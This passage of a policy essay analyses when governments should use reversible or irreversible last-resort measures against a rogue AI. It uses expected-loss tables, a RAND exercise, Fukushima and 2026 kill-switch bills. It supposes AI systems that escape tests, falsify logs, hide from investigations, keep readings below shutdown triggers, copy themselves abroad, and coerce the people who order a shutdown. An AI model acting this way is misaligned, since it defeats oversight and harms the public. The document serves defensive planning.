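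The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to mobilise against further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They thought it would be very difficult to mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time.

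They also looked for actions that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots. Fear of further attacks pushed them towards more aggressive responses.

Players in all four runs wanted to counterattack once they knew that AI agents were responsible, but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Two groups discussed whether civilians should help, perhaps by destroying machines that the AI might control. Some players objected that civilians could destroy equipment needed to end the crisis.

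The exercise is good evidence of what officials would want to know, but it can't show which response would have worked. It was also easier than a real emergency in one way, because the organisers eventually told the players who was responsible.

### Three options

To represent this kind of choice, the example needs a third option. Suppose the government could also take a reversible measure, such as disconnecting suspect data centres for a few days, which costs 3 and stops a real threat with probability 0.3. The irreversible measure still costs 20 and stops the threat with probability 0.6. If the government takes neither measure, the ordinary defences stop the threat with probability 0.1. Each probability covers the whole response, including any defences that survive the measure.

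With a threatened loss of 100, the expected losses are

- 90p for holding back
- 3 + 70p for the reversible measure
- 20 + 40p for the irreversible measure

| Probability of the threat (p) | Hold back | Reversible measure | Irreversible measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 | 24 |
| 0.3 | 27 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 38 | 40 |
| 0.7 | 63 | 52 | 48 |
| 0.9 | 81 | 66 | 56 |

Holding back has the lowest expected loss if p is below 0.15. The reversible measure is best between 0.15 and about 0.57, and the irreversible one is best above that. Without the reversible measure, the irreversible one would be worth using from 0.40. The reversible measure therefore raises the threshold for the last resort considerably, even though it fails 70 per cent of the time.

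The ministry that puts the probability of the threat at 0.1 would hold back, and the one that puts it at 0.9 would use the irreversible measure. At their average of 0.5, the best option is the reversible measure, which neither would choose. The reversible measure is a reasonable compromise because it is only 1 worse than holding back on the first ministry's figures, and 10 worse than the irreversible measure on the second's. The irreversible measure would be 15 worse than holding back on the first ministry's figures, and holding back would be 25 worse than the irreversible measure on the second's.

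The more cautious rules still give different answers. Holding back is best under maximin, because its largest possible loss is 100, compared with 103 for the reversible measure and 120 for the irreversible one. If p could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, the irreversible measure is best under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, because its highest expected loss is 52, compared with 59 for the reversible one. But if the irreversible measure's efficacy might be only 0.5, its highest expected loss is 60, and the reversible measure is slightly better.

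We can also include the RAND players' problem. Suppose advisers think there is a 60 per cent chance that an AI system is attacking, a 30 per cent chance that a foreign state is, and a 10 per cent chance that there is no serious threat. The reversible measure works equally well against either attacker, so its expected loss is 3 + 0.9 × 70 = 66. The irreversible measure is useless against the state and destroys the ordinary defences, so its expected loss is 20 + 0.6 × 40 + 0.3 × 100 = 74, compared with 56 if any attacker were certain to be an AI system. If the total chance of an attack stays at 90 per cent, the irreversible measure has the lower expected loss only when the chance of an AI attack is above 73 per cent.

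Most alarms will be far below these thresholds. Parekh (2026), citing Axios, reports in *AI* that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour in September 2026. Suppose one such episode in 10,000 would lead to a catastrophe if nobody stopped it. To raise p for a particular episode to 0.57, officials would need evidence about 13,000 times as likely to appear if the threat was real as if it was not. One worrying log file would not be enough, but finding copies of the AI in several countries that keep returning after people delete them might be.

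### Using the reversible measure first

The government could also use the reversible measure first and the irreversible one only if it fails. Suppose everyone can see whether the first measure worked, the two measures fail independently and the delay does no harm. The expected loss is then

3 + 0.7p × (20 + 0.4 × 100) = 3 + 42p

which is lower than for using the irreversible measure at once, whatever p is. At p = 0.5 it is 24 instead of 40.

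However, the failures are unlikely to be independent. A system that survives the disconnection of some data centres because it has copies abroad may survive a national power cut for the same reason. If the irreversible measure would stop every threat that the reversible one would, its chance of working after the reversible one has failed is 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, instead of 0.6. Even then, starting with the reversible measure is better if nothing else changes.

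The irreversible measure may also become less likely to work because the system spreads during the first attempt. If its chance of working halves from 0.43 to 0.21, the two-step plan has an expected loss of 65 at p = 0.9, compared with 56 for using the irreversible measure immediately. At that p, the government should try the reversible measure first only if the irreversible one would still have at least a 0.36 chance of working afterwards. The argument for skipping the reversible measure is therefore strongest when the threat is nearly certain and spreading fast.

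The government may also be unable to tell whether the reversible measure has worked. At p = 0.5, there would be a 0.35 chance that a threat remained. Following up with a measure that then had a 0.43 chance of working would save 0.35 × 0.43 × 100 = 15, less than its cost of 20, so the government would do better to stop there. This situation could be common, since Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities.

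### An opponent that adapts

Unlike a virus, a capable AI system might be able to read the government's plans. It could then hide, prepare for the measure or mislead the people who decide whether to use it.

An all-clear is less informative if a dangerous system can hide. In the earlier example, an investigation that was right 80 per cent of the time lowered p from 0.5 to 0.2 if it found nothing. Suppose a dangerous system recognises the investigation and passes it 80 per cent of the time, as often as a harmless one. An all-clear then leaves p at 0.5. The system might also wait to reveal itself until it was hard to stop, in which case p would rise only after efficacy had fallen.

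An opponent's preparation directly reduces a measure's efficacy. An AI system that expects a power cut could copy itself to other countries or to sites with their own generators. If this lowers the irreversible measure's efficacy from 0.6 to below 0.47, the reversible measure is better even when the threat is certain. A government that relies on an estimate made before the system began to prepare would overrate the irreversible measure.

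The AI system or a hostile state could also fake a signpost. A system that expects people to shut it down might attack sooner, so visible preparations for a drastic measure could increase the danger.

These arguments mostly concern systems more capable than today's. In the September incident, the monitors detected the model quickly, but the shutdown mechanism failed. People can also sometimes obtain a copy of an AI opponent and study it, which they can't do with a human enemy. Players in the RAND exercise wanted this ability. People could test some countermeasures on a captured copy before using them, although the copy might behave differently in a test.

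### Retaliation by other states

A measure with effects abroad can start a second crisis. Vermeer thought, for example, that an electromagnetic pulse might provoke retaliation. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that another state retaliates and causes a further loss of 100, whether or not the AI threat was real. This adds 5 to the expected loss from the irreversible measure and raises its threshold from 0.57 to 0.73. If the chance of retaliation is 13 per cent or more, the irreversible measure is never better than the reversible one.

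Diplomacy could reduce this risk. Players in all four RAND runs thought cooperation with other countries, including China, would be vital, and that a back channel to China about rogue AI would help. They also wanted ways to deter states from exploiting the crisis. A government would have to arrange most of this in advance, because other governments might not believe its explanation after a surprise nuclear explosion in space.

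### A small chance of extinction

The main argument for drastic action is that extinction would be so much worse than a blackout that even a small chance of it justifies acting. If the threatened loss is 10,000 instead of 100, the irreversible measure is worth using when p is above 0.57 per cent, a threshold that almost any serious alarm would exceed.

One reply is that most catastrophes would not end in extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people live in many places and circumstances, so anyone who argues that a catastrophe would end in extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. Evidence that one of these would fail is not evidence that the others would. This reply weakens the original argument but does not defeat it. If one catastrophe in a hundred ended in extinction, the average loss from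 an unstopped threat would be about 200, and the threshold would be 0.28.

The reply to Pascal's mugger applies here too. If p is 5 per cent, the irreversible measure is 0.05 × 0.3 = 1.5 percentage points more likely than the reversible one to avert the disaster. A 1.5 per cent chance that the irreversible measure starts an equally terrible war cancels that benefit.

A further objection is that some measures can be used only once, so a government that uses one on a false alarm won't have it when a real threat comes. Suppose f is the probability of a later threat that the government would recognise and could fight just as effectively with the measure. Losing the measure then adds about f to the threshold. With a threatened loss of 10,000 and f at 5 per cent, the threshold rises from 0.57 per cent to about 5.6 per cent. The possibility of extinction is therefore a reason to save the measure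 for the most convincing threat, as well as to use it.

These replies leave a case for acting on a fairly low probability if the measure is unlikely to cause a disaster and people could use it again. The reversible measure fits these conditions much better than a nuclear pulse does.

### Weakening people's own defences

A failed measure may also make the original threat worse. Suppose people without power or communications fight the AI less effectively, so the threat causes a loss of 130 instead of 100. The expected loss from the irreversible measure is then 20 + 52p, and its threshold rises from 0.57 to 0.94.

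A shutdown gives people an advantage only if they can manage without the infrastructure for longer than the AI can. Supporters can argue that an AI system needs electricity and computers, while people lived without them for thousands of years. But billions of people now depend on powered water systems, hospitals and food supplies, and the AI may have better backup power than they do.

### Prevention and resilience

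Preventing the threat is more valuable when the available remedies are weak. At p = 0.5, using the best of the three options instead of holding back lowers the expected loss by 7, from 45 to 38. Lowering p from 0.5 to 0.4 beforehand would cut the loss by another 7, so ten percentage points of prevention are worth as much as both measures together. If the government had a perfect remedy that caused a loss of 3, the same reduction in p would be worth nothing.

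AI companies have already tried some reversible prevention. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*), and paused the training of its most capable models again in September. Some people want much more. Nate Soares, a long-standing critic of AI development, called the attack "a warning shot to not make them smarter" (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*). But a pause delays the benefits of AI, and prevention doesn't help a government that already faces an emergency.

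Resilience helps both before and during a shutdown. If backup systems cut the damage from the irreversible measure from 20 to 10, the threshold for using it falls from 0.57 to 0.23. That makes the measure a more credible option, but leaders might then use it too readily. Backup systems that protect people from a shutdown may also protect them from the AI, which would raise the threshold. If they halve the threatened loss as well as the damage from the measure, the threshold is 0.47. If they halve only the threatened loss, the irreversible measure is never the best option.

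Building resilience makes sense in all of these cases because it lowers the loss whichever option the government chooses. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) has a similar aim. It recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, as part of a strategy to avoid disaster and keep its long-term options open whatever course AI takes. The RAND players made more specific requests, including secure communications and backups for finance, food and health care.

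### A treaty to halt development

The most ambitious form of prevention would be a treaty that stops the development of dangerous AI. Yudkowsky and Soares propose one in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Countries that signed the treaty would promise not to develop artificial superintelligence or allow work that brings it materially closer.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) used this proposal to explore how to check whether decision-makers understand enough to decide. In its method, decision-makers have to show that they understand the decision, its framing, the system and its surroundings, and the safety argument. They should be able to explain each of these, predict the effects of a change and revise their view when evidence fails. They also list what they don't understand. If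 the decision depends on one of those gaps, they have to resolve it, justify relying on someone else's judgement or refuse to decide.

Barrett and colleagues broke the book's argument into four claims:

- current techniques can produce superintelligence
- it would not be aligned with human survival
- it would overpower human oversight
- the first lethal failure would be final

A government also needs reasons to believe that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that the treaty must start now. Barrett and colleagues found that the book argues for these two claims far less fully. Supporters of any last resort can leave the same gap, because evidence of a real threat doesn't show that their measure is the right one or that it can't wait.

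The evidence about superintelligence is also unusual because superintelligence has no predecessors. Engineers can test an existing system, and for a new design of a familiar type they can rely on its predecessors and on mature theory. For superintelligence, Barrett and colleagues say that people can judge only the quality of the reasoning and of the process by which experts reached agreement. They recommend making such decisions in ways that increase understanding, for example by deploying a system gradually.

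A treaty allows this more easily than a nuclear pulse does. A country could withdraw and resume development if the danger turned out to be small, though it might have lost benefits from AI and fallen behind countries that never signed. A country that refuses to sign can still do so later, but only if the catastrophe hasn't happened by then. The treaty therefore resembles a reversible measure with serious drawbacks.

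Barrett and colleagues did not find out whether any head of government understands enough to decide on the measure. They had no time to work out the personal tests for the treaty. They did design such tests for a fictional robotics company, but did not try them on anyone. They expect that leaders far from the technology would mostly have to judge whether someone else understands it.

Refusing to decide is also less useful in an emergency, because it has the same effect as holding back. But ministers can take a smaller step without understanding everything. In the example, a minister who is confident that p is above 0.15 but can't tell whether it is above 0.57 has enough reason to use the reversible measure.

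## Settling in advance who decides and on what evidence

A minister who knows that a last resort is worth using above a probability of 0.57 still needs to know who may give the order, what evidence counts, and who can carry it out. If nobody settles these questions beforehand, officials will have to settle them during the emergency.

### Why write the rule before the emergency

One reason to settle these questions in advance is that collecting the inputs and agreeing on them takes time, even though few of the methods compared earlier take long once the inputs are ready. In 1976 American officials had months, and they still never said what evidence would make them stop vaccinating against swine flu.

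Another reason is that the people in charge may be deceived. In Colgan and colleagues' example, the AI agent gives falsified logs to the firm running it. A capable system might also persuade or coerce whoever could order a shutdown, or break into the computers that would transmit the order. A rule written beforehand can require some evidence from a source the system can't reach, such as an engineer in the building. It can also give the people who carry out the order a way to check that it came from a real minister.

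Interests also distort judgement. In the original example, acting on a false alarm loses 20 and acting on a real threat gains 40 on average, so acting is worthwhile once the probability of a real threat exceeds one third. An official who expects to be blamed for a false alarm, and counts that blame as a further loss of 30, will wait until the probability reaches 0.56. One who fears blame for doing nothing, and counts that as a further loss of 40, will act at 0.20. A company that bears the whole cost of a shutdown but only a tenth of the catastrophe would spend 20 to save itself at most 6, so it should never act out of self-interest. It may still act out of conscience or fear of the law, but a government would be unwise to rely on that.

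Officials can settle in advance who decides without knowing what the threat will look like. They have more reason to leave the choice of measure fairly open, since nobody can foresee the emergency and a detailed rule may fit it badly.

### Automatic triggers and authorised escalation

Some emergency rules take effect automatically. On American stock exchanges, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent. At 20 per cent it stops for the day. These halts took effect four times in March 2020. A mistaken halt at 7 or 13 per cent delays trading by only 15 minutes, so there is little reason to require anyone's approval.

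Nuclear reactors have a similar system, called a scram. When instruments detect a dangerous reading, control rods automatically enter the core within seconds and stop the chain reaction. If the alarm is false, the owner loses some electricity production. Boiling-water reactors also have a backup that stops the reaction by flooding the core with a boron solution, which is expensive to clean up. In many older plants an operator has to start the backup by hand, so only the system with the less expensive false alarm is automatic.

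A short calculation shows why. Suppose the measure can start automatically when an alarm sounds, or officials can first investigate. To keep it simple, assume that they always recognise a false alarm, but that efficacy falls from e to e′ while they work. With p as the probability that the alarm is real, investigating saves C whenever it is false, or (1 − p)C on average. The delay costs p(e − e′)L. The automatic trigger is therefore better if

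p > C / (C + (e − e′)L)

With L at 100 and e at 0.6, the results are:

| Damage from the measure (C) | Automatic is better if efficacy would fall to 0.5 | Automatic is better if efficacy would fall to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p above 0.09 | p above 0.03 |
| 5 | p above 0.33 | p above 0.14 |
| 20 | p above 0.67 | p above 0.40 |

Officials make mistakes too, so the true thresholds are somewhat lower, but this matters less than the fact that most alarms about AI systems are false. If one unexpected episode in 10,000 would lead to a catastrophe, and investigating first would lower the response's efficacy by 0.1, an automatic response is justified only if its damage is less than about 0.001, on a scale where the catastrophe is 100. Pausing a single program could meet that standard, but cutting off a city could not.

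Automatic rules can also help cause what they are meant to prevent. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused stock trading after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The rule closed the market on two of the first four trading days, and regulators suspended it the same week. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before a halt could trap them. Automatic rules can also be evaded. An AI system that knew which reading would trigger a shutdown could keep the reading just below that level.

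Gruetzemacher, in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, reserves automatic circuit breakers for accidents, largely because an accidental spiral stops once someone breaks the connection between the systems involved, whereas an adversary adapts to the response. He thinks governments could install circuit breakers now without much political difficulty. Escalation against an adversary would need the kind of authorisation countries use for national security.

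OpenAI's 30-minute rule, with its pause by default, is a useful compromise for low-stakes measures. A measure that nobody can undo should not be taken until a named person approves it, though the alarm can start the preparations automatically.

### How many people should have to agree

A rule that requires authorisation has to specify how many people must give it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied groups whose members all want the common good and can each take some action alone. Such a group will act more often than it should, because the member with the most favourable estimate of the action's value can go ahead even if everyone else disagrees. They called this the unilateralist's curse.

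Suppose there is no threat, but five parties can each use a last resort, and each independently has a 0.1 probability of wrongly favouring it. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵ = 0.59, so the chance that at least one acts is 41 per cent. Adding equally careful parties raises this chance, to 88 per cent with 20 parties.

Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite risk, that the group fails to act when it should. If the threat is real and each of five parties independently has a 0.9 probability of rightly favouring action, all five will agree only 59 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues also recognised that any one member can block a good initiative under such a rule.

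The next table compares four rules in the original example, with a 50% chance that the threat is real. A false alarm again counts as a loss of 20, and a missed threat as a loss of 40.

| Rule | Acts on a false alarm | Fails to act on a real threat | Average loss from mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five can act | 41% | Almost never | 4.1 |
| One official decides | 10% | 10% | 3.0 |
| Three of five must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.3 |
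| All five must agree | Almost never | 41% | 8.2 |

A single official does better than five who can each act alone, and much better than five who each have a veto. Requiring a majority of the five to agree does best by a wide margin. Reactor designers use the same idea when they require, say, two of four sensors to agree before the control rods go in.

These figures hold only if the five parties err independently. Suppose instead that there is a 5 per cent chance that a false report misleads all of them, and that each still wrongly favours acting 10 per cent of the time overall. The chance that at least one wrongly acts falls to 28 per cent, because their mistakes now tend to coincide, but the chance that a majority does so rises from 0.9 to about 5 per cent. If all five ministers read the same briefing, their vote is little more reliable than one minister's judgement. If an AI system can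 falsify data, giving the voters separate sources may help more than adding voters.

The simplest remedy Bostrom and colleagues suggested is that the parties share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. If they can't talk, each should consider what it would mean to be the only one in favour. When the others have similar information and have all held back, that is evidence against acting, much as the winner of an auction has reason to suspect that the winning bid was too high. The parties can also agree to defer to a majority or to one chosen decision-maker, even when they privately disagree. This is the "principle of conformity" in the paper's title.

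If most members of a group share a bias towards inaction, the principle may overrule a lone dissenter who is right. Still, the case for it is strong when the action is irreversible, because someone who waits can usually act later. It is particularly relevant to Vermeer's measures with global reach, because the curse applies to any group of countries that can each use them alone.

### Seawater at Fukushima

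The accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011 included both kinds of decision. When the earthquake struck on 11 March, the three operating reactors shut down automatically, as designed. A tsunami then cut off most of the plant's power, and with it the cooling that a reactor still needs after the chain reaction stops.

By the next afternoon the fresh water for Unit 1 was running out, and the plant's manager, Masao Yoshida, prepared to use seawater. Salt corrodes a reactor, so using seawater meant giving up the reactor for good. A hydrogen explosion at 3.36 p.m. damaged the hoses. Workers repaired them and began pumping seawater at 7.04 p.m.

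In Tokyo, Prime Minister Naoto Kan and his advisers were still discussing whether seawater might restart the chain reaction. They did not know that pumping had begun, although the industry minister had already told the plant's owner, TEPCO, to go ahead. A senior TEPCO executive at the prime minister's office telephoned Yoshida and told him to stop because the office had not yet approved the pumping. TEPCO's headquarters agreed. Yoshida quietly told the man in charge of the pumps to carry on whatever he heard next. He then announced over the video link that the pumping would stop, but it continued without interruption.

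TEPCO at first reported a 55-minute interruption, and opposition politicians attacked Kan for it. The company disclosed only in late May that there had been no interruption. It reprimanded Yoshida but left him in charge of the plant.

Two official inquiries examined the episode. The 2012 report of the Japanese parliament's independent commission criticised the prime minister's office for intervening directly and disrupting the chain of command. It also criticised TEPCO's headquarters for passing on the office's wishes instead of supporting the plant. The government's investigation committee concluded that such decisions should rest first with the people on site, who know most about the plant, and that ministers should step in only if the response is inadequate.

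Given what people knew that evening, Yoshida was right to refuse to stop the seawater. After twenty minutes of it the reactor was already beyond saving, so stopping would have ended the cooling and gained nothing. The danger of a renewed chain reaction was more a reason to add boron, which workers did later, than to leave the fuel dry. It is less clear whether his refusal changed the outcome, because the core had probably melted before the seawater arrived, and later analyses found that much of the water leaked into other pipes on the way.

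But it was an alarming way to make decisions. The outcome depended on one man's willingness to disobey and deceive his superiors, who then made plans based on false information. Another manager might have obeyed, or might have disobeyed a correct order. A rule for a last resort should therefore specify who may start the measure, who may halt it once it has begun, and on what grounds they may halt it. Whoever is authorized to start it need not also be authorized to halt it.

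### The law in December 2026

No American law yet gives an official a dedicated power to shut down an AI system, although several proposals would create one.

The most detailed is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which the Democrat Ted Lieu introduced on 23 July with a Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran. Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to restrict or shut down a system after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. Any of these would qualify:

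- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in damage
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the system's pursuit of a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The last two require no harm, so the standard is lower than it first seems. Such an incident is weak evidence of a coming catastrophe, but the order has to be proportionate, and a minor incident could justify suspending a single account. It is less clear whether a model that escapes from a test counts as being outside testing. The bill should settle this, since one of OpenAI's models had broken out of a testing environment only the week before, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

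A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and could later go to a federal appeals court, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it, so that a mistaken shutdown could be undone.

The bill would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down their systems, but not to test that ability. Officials would check compliance only after giving an order. The failed automatic shutdown at OpenAI in September is a good reason to test first.

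It also covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology, and systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. Lieu has said that, as written, it would not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, according to a news report on his office's website. It might not help in Colgan and colleagues' example either. The mid-sized firm that runs the agent probably earns too little, and the developer, which is large enough, has no operational control over the agent it would be ordered to stop.

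Lieu, who will chair the House Democrats' caucus, wants Congress to pass shutdown powers before the new members take their seats, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). McEachran reports that two related House bills followed in September. The Stop Rogue AI Act is about federal standards for controlling AI agents, and the Republican Tom Kean introduced an AI Emergency Button Act. The SAFE AI Act, which exists only as an outline, would allow emergency action against models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that nobody has specified what evidence would meet that standard.

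The federal government has some powers it can use in the meantime. Roll Call reports that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models. After Senator Sanders announced a national emergency over AI, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) pointed out that only the president can declare one. Neither power was designed to stop a system that is already out of control.

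On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order gives nobody the power to shut anything down, though many people describe it as a kill-switch order. It required a state agency to report by 16 November on the feasibility and likely effectiveness of several changes to the law. One was a compulsory kill switch for the most advanced models, with an independent organisation continuously checking that it works. Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) reports that Newsom vetoed a bill with a similar requirement in 2024.

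Recommendations published on 18 November say the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and companies should have verified plans for containing their models, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the power would apply when a company refuses to act, and that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut them down. Companies would also have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. All of this needs legislation, and lawmakers can introduce bills from 7 December.

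The word "emergency" still needs a definition. Legislators could start from an existing law, the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), which defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several ways, including by evading the control of its developer or user. Under this standard, officials wouldn't have to wait for the harm to occur, but they would have to estimate its probability, and the definition doesn't specify how high that probability must be.

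Anthropic has proposed that the state instead ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*. A judge has less at stake in the outcome than either the company or the governor. But going to court is much better suited to a dispute about a planned release, when a few weeks' delay does little harm, than to stopping a system that is copying itself.

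The British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September (Hale, 2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*). A British order could not stop an American data centre, so the headline's objection that American superintelligence would overwhelm the country anyway is partly right, but it is a poor reason to have no plan for systems running in Britain. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers general powers to make temporary regulations when an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur, though nobody has tried to use them against an AI system.

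| | Who could give the order | Evidence required | Testing beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | Not required |
| California's September order | Nobody | None, since it only asks for advice | Asks whether to require continuous independent checks |
| California's November recommendations | State officials | An emergency in which the company refuses to act | Developers must demonstrate a shutdown |
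| Britain | No dedicated power | No dedicated standard | No dedicated requirement |

Colgan and colleagues think proposals like these concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it. They found that the existing powers to make network companies disconnect a site are unsuitable, untested or both. They consider a court order the realistic route, but it would take time.

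A demonstration of the kind California is considering would test only the company's part in disconnecting a system. Drills that include officials could also test whether an official can find out where the system is running, reach the person able to disconnect it, and prove that the order is genuine.

### A checklist

Anyone judging a rule for using a last resort can ask:

- **Trigger:** Does it name something people can observe, and does at least some of the evidence come from a source the opponent can't falsify?
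- **Efficacy:** Does it require evidence that the measure would work, as well as evidence of the threat?
- **Default:** If nobody decides in time, does the measure start or not, and does that match the cost of a false alarm?
- **Authority:** Who gives the order, who replaces that person, and how many others must agree on the basis of separate evidence?
- **Execution:** Who physically carries it out, and have they practised with the officials who would give the order?
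- **Stopping:** Who may halt the measure once it has begun, and what must people verify before they lift it?
- **Review:** When does the rule expire unless someone renews it?
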